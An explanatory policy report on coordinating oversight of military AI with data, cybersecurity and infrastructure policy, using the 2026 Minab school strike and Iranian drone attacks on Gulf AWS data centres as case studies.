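# Coordinating Oversight of Military AI with Data, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Policy

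## What oversight of military AI needs from data, security and infrastructure policy

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance footage, plan supplies, suggest targets and, in some weapons, carry out attacks. Oversight means that people with the power to stop or correct these systems approve, supervise, monitor and investigate them. Defence ministries write most of the rules for oversight, but overseers rely on things the ministries often do not control: records that other agencies keep, software that outside companies write and patch, and power, telecoms and data centres that civilian firms run.

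Different officials make policy for data, cybersecurity and infrastructure. Data governance consists of the rules and practices that keep data accurate, current, traceable and available to those who need it. Cybersecurity policy deals with intrusion into software and networks. Infrastructure policy deals with critical infrastructure, meaning facilities and services whose loss would seriously harm a society. It also deals with the resilience of that infrastructure, which is its ability to keep working, or recover quickly, after failure or attack. Governance is fragmented when separate bodies make rules for parts of one system and none is responsible for the whole.

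### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that states have not agreed on a definition for international talks, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on the term in the American debate either. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and suggests targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these systems. Israel's Lavender and Gospel draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Ukraine used MetaConstellation, a product of the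 US company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence and guide long-range strikes.

Only the autonomous weapon acts without a person's decision. That is a real moral and legal difference, but it matters less for oversight than one might expect. Both kinds of system use the same sorts of maps, networks and suppliers, so an error in any of these can reach both. The human decision that separates them can also involve little judgment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output), short decision times and the machine's speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The paper is about people who watch a weapon and can intervene, but an officer with a screen of suggested targets and two minutes for each is under much the same pressure.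 Its claim that such supervision "collapses" is probably too strong as a general rule. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, treat automation bias as a fault that training can reduce, along with the opposite fault of never trusting the machine.

A hypothetical drone films a border region for a day at a time, carries two missiles, and sends its footage by satellite to an operator several hundred kilometres away. Its software picks out vehicles and checks them against a map that marks hospitals, homes and military sites. A commercial data centre stores the footage and does the heavier analysis. In its ordinary mode, the drone proposes a target and waits. A commander can also switch on a second mode, for a set area and a set hour, in which the drone picks vehicles and fires on them itself. The aircraft, map, satellite link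 and code are the same in both modes, so changing one setting turns decision support into an autonomous weapon. Because of this sort of overlap, *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

### The four stages of oversight

Officials approve the drone before use, operators and commanders supervise it in use, its owners monitor it over time, and investigators examine what happened if something goes wrong. At each stage, the people responsible need current data, trustworthy software and working infrastructure, which they usually have to get from someone else.

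Officials approve a military drone on the basis of tests, which are useful only if the test conditions resemble real ones. If the trial team loads a map that surveyors corrected last week and the squadron later flies with one that is three years old, the officials have in effect approved a different drone. Data managers therefore have to supply the source and date of every map layer and commit to how often they will refresh it. Security staff have to show that the code on the aircraft is the code the testers examined, including the components that subcontractors wrote. Officials also need to know which satellite and data centre the drone will use, who else depends on them, and how the drone behaves when either fails, none of which they can learn from a trial over a clear link on a quiet range.

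Once the drone is in the air, its link to the operator matters most, because without it the operator can neither see a target nor call off an attack. Several armies already have detailed procedures for drones that lose their signal. Persi Paoli and Afina recommend similar procedures for AI systems, together with manual overrides, geofences (boundaries outside which a weapon may not operate) and time limits after which the system must check in with a person. These measures are sensible, but they have their own dependencies. A geofence works only while the drone can determine its position correctly, and an enemy can send it false navigation signals. A check-in needs the same link whose loss it is meant to guard against. The operator must also be able to trust the display. If an intruder has altered the map, or the data office never sent the latest one, even an attentive operator will approve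 the wrong target.

Monitoring a deployed system is duller than testing it beforehand and easier to neglect. A drone that passed its tests in spring may do worse by autumn because refugees have moved onto a road that used to carry only army lorries, the enemy has learned to disguise vehicles, or a supplier has changed the code. To notice the decline, the drone's owners need records that compare its suggestions with what later proved true, which is a matter of data governance. They need security teams to tell them about newly found flaws and every patch. They also need infrastructure companies to tell them when traffic is rerouted or processing moves to another site, since a company may regard such changes as routine maintenance and not report them.

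If the drone then hits a clinic, investigators will want to know which version of the map it carried, what the software proposed, what the operator saw and for how long, and who gave which order. Persi Paoli and Afina recommend automatic system audit trails and a logbook of orders in the operations room, partly so that investigators can examine alleged violations of the law of war. This requires a rule on how long to keep the logs, protection against alteration (including by the people under investigation), and servers that stay intact. If the data centre overwrites footage after thirty days and the complaint arrives on the fortieth, the best evidence will be gone even if nobody acted in bad faith.

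### The main defence rules

International law applies most directly to the approval stage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would breach international law in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a review procedure or require publication, and lawyers disagree over whether software that only suggests targets counts as a means or method of warfare. A reviewer of the hypothetical drone would ask, among other things, whether its crew can direct it at a specific military target, which depends on the map and the link. If the reviewer assumes that both are good, the legal finding holds only while they remain good.

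The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. The main one on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this text nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Allies do not share this wording, and Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations, according to an article on the Australian Army's website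 The Cove.

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some others, chiefly supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by hitting equipment. The invented drone needs both approvals because it has an autonomous mode and flies to attack. The deputy secretary may waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

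Much of the text covers testing and cybersecurity. Developers must verify hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must run repeated cyber tests, test again after later changes, and show that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Before fielding, the reviewers must confirm that there is a system for monitoring changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use. The definition of failure includes degraded communications, coding errors, jamming, false signals and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or obtain further input from the operator, so a drone that has lost its communications link can only break off.

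The directive therefore accounts for a weapon's dependence on data, security and communications, but it binds only organisations inside the department. The working group that advises the reviewers draws its members from the department's policy, legal, testing, acquisition and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, and includes no civilian regulator, cloud company or satellite operator. The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. If the invented drone carried no missiles and instead passed targets to a fighter aircraft, the directive would no longer cover it, even though an outdated map would do the same damage.

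The text also sets no period for keeping records of an attack. Senators proposed a partial fix in mid-2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft rules would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate draft of the annual defence act that would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. At present, outsiders can check little. When the news site DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon.

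The 2023 version may soon be replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but by early December no new text appeared to be public, so the January 2023 version was still the latest available. In a letter on the directive, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked whether anyone had analysed the risks of rewriting it so quickly.

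*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for drones and robotic weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and is asking Congress to give the command acquisition powers. The 2023 directive assigns design and testing duties to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. A new command that buys its own weapons would presumably need to be added to that list.

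### Who runs each area and what they may inspect

The directive's limits would matter less if people outside the department could examine its work, or if the department could examine work done elsewhere. Powers differ between countries, but each body can usually examine only one part of the drone.

| Body | What it usually runs | What it may inspect in the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Weapon approval, military networks, rules for use | The aircraft, test results and military logs; a supplier's code and servers only as far as the contract allows |
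| Data protection authority | Data protection, the law on how organisations may collect, store, use and share personal data | A civilian company's handling of faces and number plates in footage; often little or nothing in military hands |
| Cyber agency | Security standards, warnings, help after incidents | Civilian networks and essential services; a military or intelligence authority usually covers military networks |
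| Infrastructure regulator | Licences and reliability rules for power, telecoms and sometimes data centres | The operator's outages and backup plans, but not the military traffic |
| Private operator | The satellites, servers and software themselves | Its own equipment and logs, often without knowing the customer's purpose |

Many of the gaps come from defence exclusions, clauses that take military or national security activity out of a law's scope. The data centre is a difficult case because it is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. The infrastructure regulator can ask about the data centre's generators and the ministry can ask about its own footage, but there may be no one responsible for asking how a generator failure would affect the drone.

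Private operators know their own systems best but have the weakest public duties. Mishra and colleagues observe that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions of a few technology firms. The White House memorandum partly addresses this by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision concerns deliberate interference by a supplier and would do little about accidental disruptions, such as a flood at the supplier's facility.

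Even within one government, the work is divided into separate tasks. The same memorandum orders a new weapons directive, a plan for access to computing, exchanges of data and models, a strategy for baseline AI security, and standard test methods, each with its own deadline and group of officials. The tasks are less separate than the list suggests, because the secretary of defence has a part in all five and the director of the National Security Agency in four. But the Department of Homeland Security, which looks after much of the country's civilian critical infrastructure, has a named role only in the security strategy.

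### Three forms of fragmentation

Fragmented governance can let down the drone's overseers in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

Sometimes one office doesn't share information that another needs, even though no law prevents it. For example, a land registry may have a record that a warehouse became a clinic two years ago, but nobody tells the office that builds the drone's map. The two offices need a way to share updates and a person whose job is to check that it works.

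Sometimes the rules leave a gap. The ministry's rules cover the drone, the regulator's rules cover the data centre's service to the public, and no rule requires anyone to check whether the drone's main and backup links run through the same building. Everyone can comply fully and the drone can still lose both links in one fire. Better communication between the ministry and the regulator would not help, because nobody has collected the information they would need to share. Somebody with authority over both has to create a duty to check and assign it.

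Sometimes the rules conflict. A security office may order an urgent patch within days, while the weapons rules call for tests of changed software. (In the United States, an official may also have to grant an authority to operate, which formally accepts the security risk of running a system on a government network.) Or data protection law may limit how long a company can keep footage of identifiable people, and investigators may need that footage a year later. In these cases, both offices know the facts and are doing their jobs, but nobody with authority over both has decided which rule gives way.

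Many failures do not stem from problems with data, cybersecurity or infrastructure. If a commander has the right map, a working link and a clear warning but strikes anyway, no coordination between agencies would have changed that choice. The same is true of a minister who hears from every office and accepts the risk.

### The kinds of cost

The most serious harm is the death of civilians near the target and of a country's own troops. Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an incident could also lead other countries to restrict American basing or overflight rights. Outages can also harm civilians. If an attack disables the data centre a drone relies on, the hospital or bank that rents the next rack loses service too. When a ministry and a supplier disagree over terms, they end up in litigation, and then the ministry has to pay to buy, test and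 approve a replacement. Duplicated compliance work is less visible. A software company may have to prove the same security facts to four offices in four formats, and small suppliers may decide that military work is not worth the effort.

Delay is another concern. In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The complaint is worth considering, since a drone protects nobody while it awaits approval. Extra coordination can lengthen the wait, but it can also shorten it if one test satisfies several offices.

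These harms have no common measure, and some are much better documented than others. Lawsuits and outages produce filings, invoices and timestamps, but duplicated paperwork is usually counted in general overheads. A death that a corrected map would have prevented is recorded as a map error only if somebody kept the logs.

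## The Minab school strike: target data held in unconnected systems

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building appeared to be a school, but had recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets.

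The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates people give it. The Minab case is therefore about decision support and the data behind it, and the American rules on autonomous weapons barely apply.

### The attack and the death toll

Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the building. AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers in Minab heard the news and started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, quotes a surviving teacher who said the first missile came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Other accounts report three missiles, and AP could not establish how many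 hit the school. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile then struck that room.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest count comes from the county prosecutor, who in April lowered an earlier Iranian total of 168. The prosecutor's list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars spent months matching names across dozens of sources and identified at least 157 dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or under. Its upper figure is 168.

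The highest count, 182, seems to rest on a confusion. Some outlets gave the Iranian state media figure of 168 as the total, while others gave it as the number of children and added 14 adults. CNN used the higher count, for example in Cohen's report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. But Airwars and the prosecutor agree on 120 or so children, so the higher count probably includes many adults twice. American politicians often use a number in between. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter from 25 Democrats gives about 120 children and at least 175 dead in total, an early figure from Iranian authorities. The best-documented range is 156 to 168.

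### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound. By 2016 a fence divided the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, describes painted walls, play areas and sports fields in recent images and calls the site unmistakably a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the changes in the imagery "subtle". Both descriptions could be fair, since someone confirming a naval base could easily overlook a playground that would be obvious to someone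 looking for a school. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

The military's target planners rely on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the DIA's official catalogue of foreign military forces and sites. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a newer digital intelligence tool that was not connected to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a connection. Staff reviewed the Minab site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated its MIDB entry.

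Early accounts differ on what the planners believed they were hitting. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or the planners had mistaken the school for it. Most later reports say the planners believed they were hitting the naval base.

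The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If that is right, the pictures date from about 2019, about three years after the fence went up. The planners would then have had an image showing a separate building with its own entrance, still labeled as a military site. Newer images might have helped, but someone also had to question the label.

DIA has been building a replacement for MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which should automate much of the updating but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Stale target data was a familiar problem before then. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of it was 10 or even 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson spoke in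 general terms about its analysts' thorough work.

Old software is only part of the explanation. A database that people update by hand stays current only where they have time to check it. The New York Times reported, in a passage quoted in Raw Story's *Trump goal that resulted in deadly school attack questioned as priority*, that DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, while Iran's navy had not been a top priority. President Trump then made the navy a main target of the war, so the military needed good data on buildings that its analysts had for years had little reason to recheck.

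Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a law or secrecy rule kept the 2019 note from the target planners. DIA, which runs both MIDB and MARS, could have had someone copy such notes across by hand while it waited for the new system. The secretary of defence could have ordered this, and Congress, which had the auditors' warning for more than five years, could have made funding depend on it.

### The warnings and the optional check

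If CNN's sources are right, the unlinked note only partly explains the strike on the school. They said that built-in alerts on the platform staff use to develop targets warned repeatedly that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed checking again. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and CENTCOM did not reply when The New Arab asked about their account.

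The two explanations are compatible, but they place responsibility on different people. The note was stranded through years of neglect across several offices. Particular commanders decided to bypass the alerts shortly before the war, and they could have done so just as easily with a modern database. But an alert about the age of a record is much less informative than a note that the building is a school. Most of the Iranian targets probably carried the same alert, in which case the commanders would have learned little from it about this one.

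American doctrine also provides for target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional and separate from target validation, which considers whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear from The Decoder's summary whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the opening strikes of a campaign.

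CENTCOM either skipped vetting, a check designed for this sort of error, or vetted the school and missed the error. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. That suggests that some form of review took place, perhaps more than once, and again found the school to be a valid target. A note in a tool that nobody else reads is not a formal way to report a doubt, and Kaine also asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts about a target and for anyone to review the target afterwards.

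### Maven and the time for each target

The Maven Smart System is decision-support software from Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports on one map and helps staff find possible targets, rank them and assign weapons to them. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that first used AI to pick out objects in drone video. In the Iran war the system also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over its terms of use. According to press reports cited by The Decoder, the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

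Nobody has shown publicly that Maven suggested the school. According to The New Arab, the site had been in the target database for well over ten years, and Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists", so it could easily have reached the strike plan without AI. Semafor's sources blame human analysts and the database. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, has acknowledged that his forces use AI tools and stressed that people make the decisions. It is still not known whether Maven displayed the site, ranked it or drew on the faulty entry, or whether anyone at CENTCOM relied on Maven when approving this strike.

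Semafor goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can review far more imagery and public information than human analysts can. This may be true of a system instructed to search the web for schools near each target. But a system that takes its labels from MIDB would have used the wrong label, and might have made it look more reliable by showing it on a clean modern map.

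Maven could also have reduced the time available to check this target, even if the software never handled the target itself. Software that produces suggestions faster than staff can check them leaves less time for every target, including those that people chose. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel. If 20 of them worked around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes. (The 20 is only an illustration, since the real staffing is not public.) In that time, a careful person could look at a recent image and search for the address, but probably could not find out where a label came from and ask another agency whether it is still accurate.

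The first-day figure may be the wrong one for the school, though. The U.S. Senate letter points out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. If the same 20 reviewers had worked eight-hour days for three five-day weeks, they would have had 2,400 hours, or 2.4 hours for each of 1,000 targets. The building was fixed and the list existed in advance, so any shortage of time came largely from decisions about when to start checking and how many people to assign.

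However, the staff may not have existed. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Decoder, reported that more than 3,000 targets were struck within days and warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

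### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military one. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts that it must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which the U.S. Senate letter describes as both a legal and a moral obligation. Whether a mistaken strike on a school is a violation depends on what the attackers could reasonably have done with the time and information they had.

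Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within two weeks that the US military "clearly" had not taken all feasible precautions. Amnesty International (2026) called the apparent failure a serious breach of international humanitarian law and raised the concern that US forces had relied on outdated intelligence. Most of the details about the database became public after these judgments and have strengthened them. The school was visible from above and listed online, and because it could not move, little would have been lost by checking it again.

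The commanders' best defence is that they must be able to rely on the intelligence agency's official database, because no headquarters can investigate every entry from scratch. That is reasonable as a general rule, but the defence is much weaker if the targeting platform had shown them an alert to recheck the intelligence, as CNN's sources say it did. The legal judgment therefore depends heavily on who saw which alert, what information it gave about this site, and what they did next.

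### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

Another set of records might have prevented the strike on the school. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the department created in late 2022 at Congress's direction, had been updating those lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that Hegseth made deep cuts to the office after taking charge of the department, and that the updating stopped.

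If the school had been on the list, planners would have had a warning that did not depend on MIDB. But Bryant also says that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and he arrived only in 2024. The cuts seem to have halted work already under way to fix the list. It is impossible to tell whether, without them, the office would have reached the school by February 2026.

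The size of CENTCOM's civilian-harm team is in dispute. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the team had shrunk from ten people to one and that its backlog would take several years to clear. CENTCOM had earlier denied that only one person was working on the mission, according to AP's *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026). The wider evidence favours the critics, because the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department had systematically failed to implement its civilian-harm policy, according to ScheerPost (2026).

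The same month, Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Another official who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from the war. With so few people looking for cases, a count of one is weak evidence that very few strikes harmed civilians.

### The missing intelligence review and the unpublished report

In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. The investigator submitted findings in April, but CENTCOM kept them for further review. Senators tried to use the annual defence bill to withhold Hegseth's travel money until Congress received the report, AP (2026) reported in June. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until at least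 after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December no version appeared to be public.

The Pentagon has moved faster in the past. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month.

A separate dispute concerns an intelligence review that did not happen. After a significant strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic matters such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and pointed to American responsibility.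 Nobody had ordered the third by early July, an omission that CNN's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

A US official, giving the Pentagon's position, told CNN that the command investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the two could not run together because the case needed an inquiry independent of the agencies involved in the strike. The official attributed the delay since April to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. One of CNN's sources disagreed, saying both reviews could have happened at once.

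The official's argument has some merit. DIA supplied the outdated data, so the agency would have been reviewing the effects of its own mistake. But CENTCOM also had a part in the strike, and it has controlled the report since April. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon should have given the report to someone else.

One source suggested another motive, that senior leaders did not want a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, a third-stage DIA review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The White House was angry, and the agency's director later lost the job. The timing makes this motive plausible, but it is one person's reading.

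The secrecy also makes it harder for the military to learn from the strike. CENTCOM has limited access to the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, according to CNN's sources, who said the material could have helped commanders still launching strikes against Iran avoid similar mistakes. The strike followed from one office not having another's information, and CENTCOM is now deliberately keeping information about it from other offices.

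### Would better coordination have prevented it?

Linking the databases would have had a fair chance of preventing the strike, because a note that a building is a school is much harder to ignore than a warning that its record is old. But much would have depended on the design. If the link had only copied the analyst's note into a comment field, someone working through a thousand entries could still have missed it, and reviewers had already looked at the site several times without changing anything. A better design would automatically suspend a target until a named person had dealt with the note. A commander could still override the suspension, but only for that specific building, and would have to leave a record.

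Some targeting experts also want an automatic check of target data against public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person for review. This would have been a useful second check in Minab because it would not have depended on anyone having read the 2019 note. It would also generate false alarms, and CNN's account suggests that commanders in a hurry may disregard alarms.

The effect of compulsory vetting is harder to estimate because nobody outside the inquiry knows whether CENTCOM vetted the target. If it did not, a requirement would probably have helped, provided that reviewers consulted recent images and other agencies' notes. If they had only compared the target with MIDB, they would have missed the error. If CENTCOM did vet the school, requiring it to do so would have changed nothing. Vetting also requires people, and according to Shanahan, the military had too few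 of them long before the war.

A slower pace would have helped only if someone had used the time to check, because the military had already had the analyst's note for nearly seven years. The alerts are the best argument for delay, since responding to them required the work that commanders apparently skipped. A planner could reasonably object that postponing the whole campaign might have lost the attackers the advantage of surprise. Holding back targets with badly outdated intelligence would have been less of a disadvantage, at least where the target was a building. Ships and missile launchers can leave, but the strike on the supposed naval facility in Minab could have waited a few days while an analyst looked at the site.

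## The attacks on Gulf data centres: military work on civilian infrastructure

On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet. By the next morning, an AWS site in Bahrain had also lost power after a drone struck nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the attacks as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind.

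Armed forces rent servers from the same companies that serve banks and hospitals. Defence ministries plan for drone attacks, central banks decide where lenders may keep customer records, and cloud companies and their customers decide how many copies of a file to keep and where. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but together they can leave every copy of a file within range of the same drones.

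### The sites Iran hit

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. *Expanding the cloud to the Middle East* (All Things Distributed, 2019), a post announcing the Bahrain region, describes the zones as separate sites with independent power, cooling and physical security. The Bahrain and UAE regions have three zones each.

The first UAE zone caught fire at about 4:30 p.m. local time after "objects" struck it, according to an AWS notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department shut off the power, including the backup generators, and AWS later said that firefighting had caused water damage. A second zone failed the same day. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two.

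In Bahrain, the first errors appeared just before 9 a.m. on 2 March. AWS called the problem a "localized power issue" and advised customers to use the other two zones. AWS took about 18 hours to confirm publicly that drones were responsible, according to the log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the data centres in the UAE, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones can easily hit so large a building. The evidence on Bahrain is less clear. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March, says the drone there may have narrowly missed the data centre or may have been attacking something else. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets, which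 goes further than the evidence on Bahrain supports.

### Lost services and lost data

GB News' *Banking app outages hit customers as Iran-US war drone strikes hit Amazon* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre stopped working, and that the apps of Alaan, a payments company, went offline. EnterpriseAM's *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* reports that its own site, which ran on AWS in the UAE, was down for more than a day. On 5 March, the governor of the Central Bank of the UAE said in *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable, and Well-Positioned* (2026) that banks were serving customers "without disruption nationwide", which may have been true that day but not for the whole week.

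On 2 March, AWS lengthened its repair estimate for Bahrain from "many hours" to "at least a day" in under six hours. A later AWS notice, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces, extended the estimate to several months.

Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that a strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain a day after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name. Citing local media, Kanchwala's *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (2026) identifies the site as the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, which houses AWS equipment. Amazon declined to discuss any particular strike, but has said that a second zone in its Bahrain region failed in April and that the whole region then went offline. The Batelco strike is the obvious explanation, though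 Amazon has not confirmed it.

By 6 May the database company MongoDB was telling customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that they could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region. AWS did not say so publicly until 15 September. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS had given up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to catch fire. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had "continued to operate normally" in March but that it now listed as affected. It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

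AWS said that most customers had moved out in time. In its notices, it did not disclose how many had not, the value of their losses, or how much revenue it lost itself by suspending some billing in both regions.

### Why three zones were not enough

Spreading a service across zones works well when the zones fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given period, and that a failure in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least two fail is

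3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or roughly one in 3,400. The first term covers the three ways of losing exactly two zones, and the second covers the loss of all three. (The 1% is an illustration and not an AWS figure.)

Adding a 1% chance that an enemy attacks the region and disables at least two zones raises the total to about 0.0103, some 35 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the attack. Better engineering inside each building barely changes this. If AWS halved each zone's ordinary failure rate, the probability without an attack would fall by three-quarters, but the total would still be about 0.01. A fourth zone in the same country would help against fires and power cuts but much less against an air campaign.

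Two zones in the UAE failed on the same day, and the standard recovery plans did not work as a result, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers are responsible for their own backups in other regions, so a company that followed the usual advice to use several zones could still have had nowhere to move its systems.

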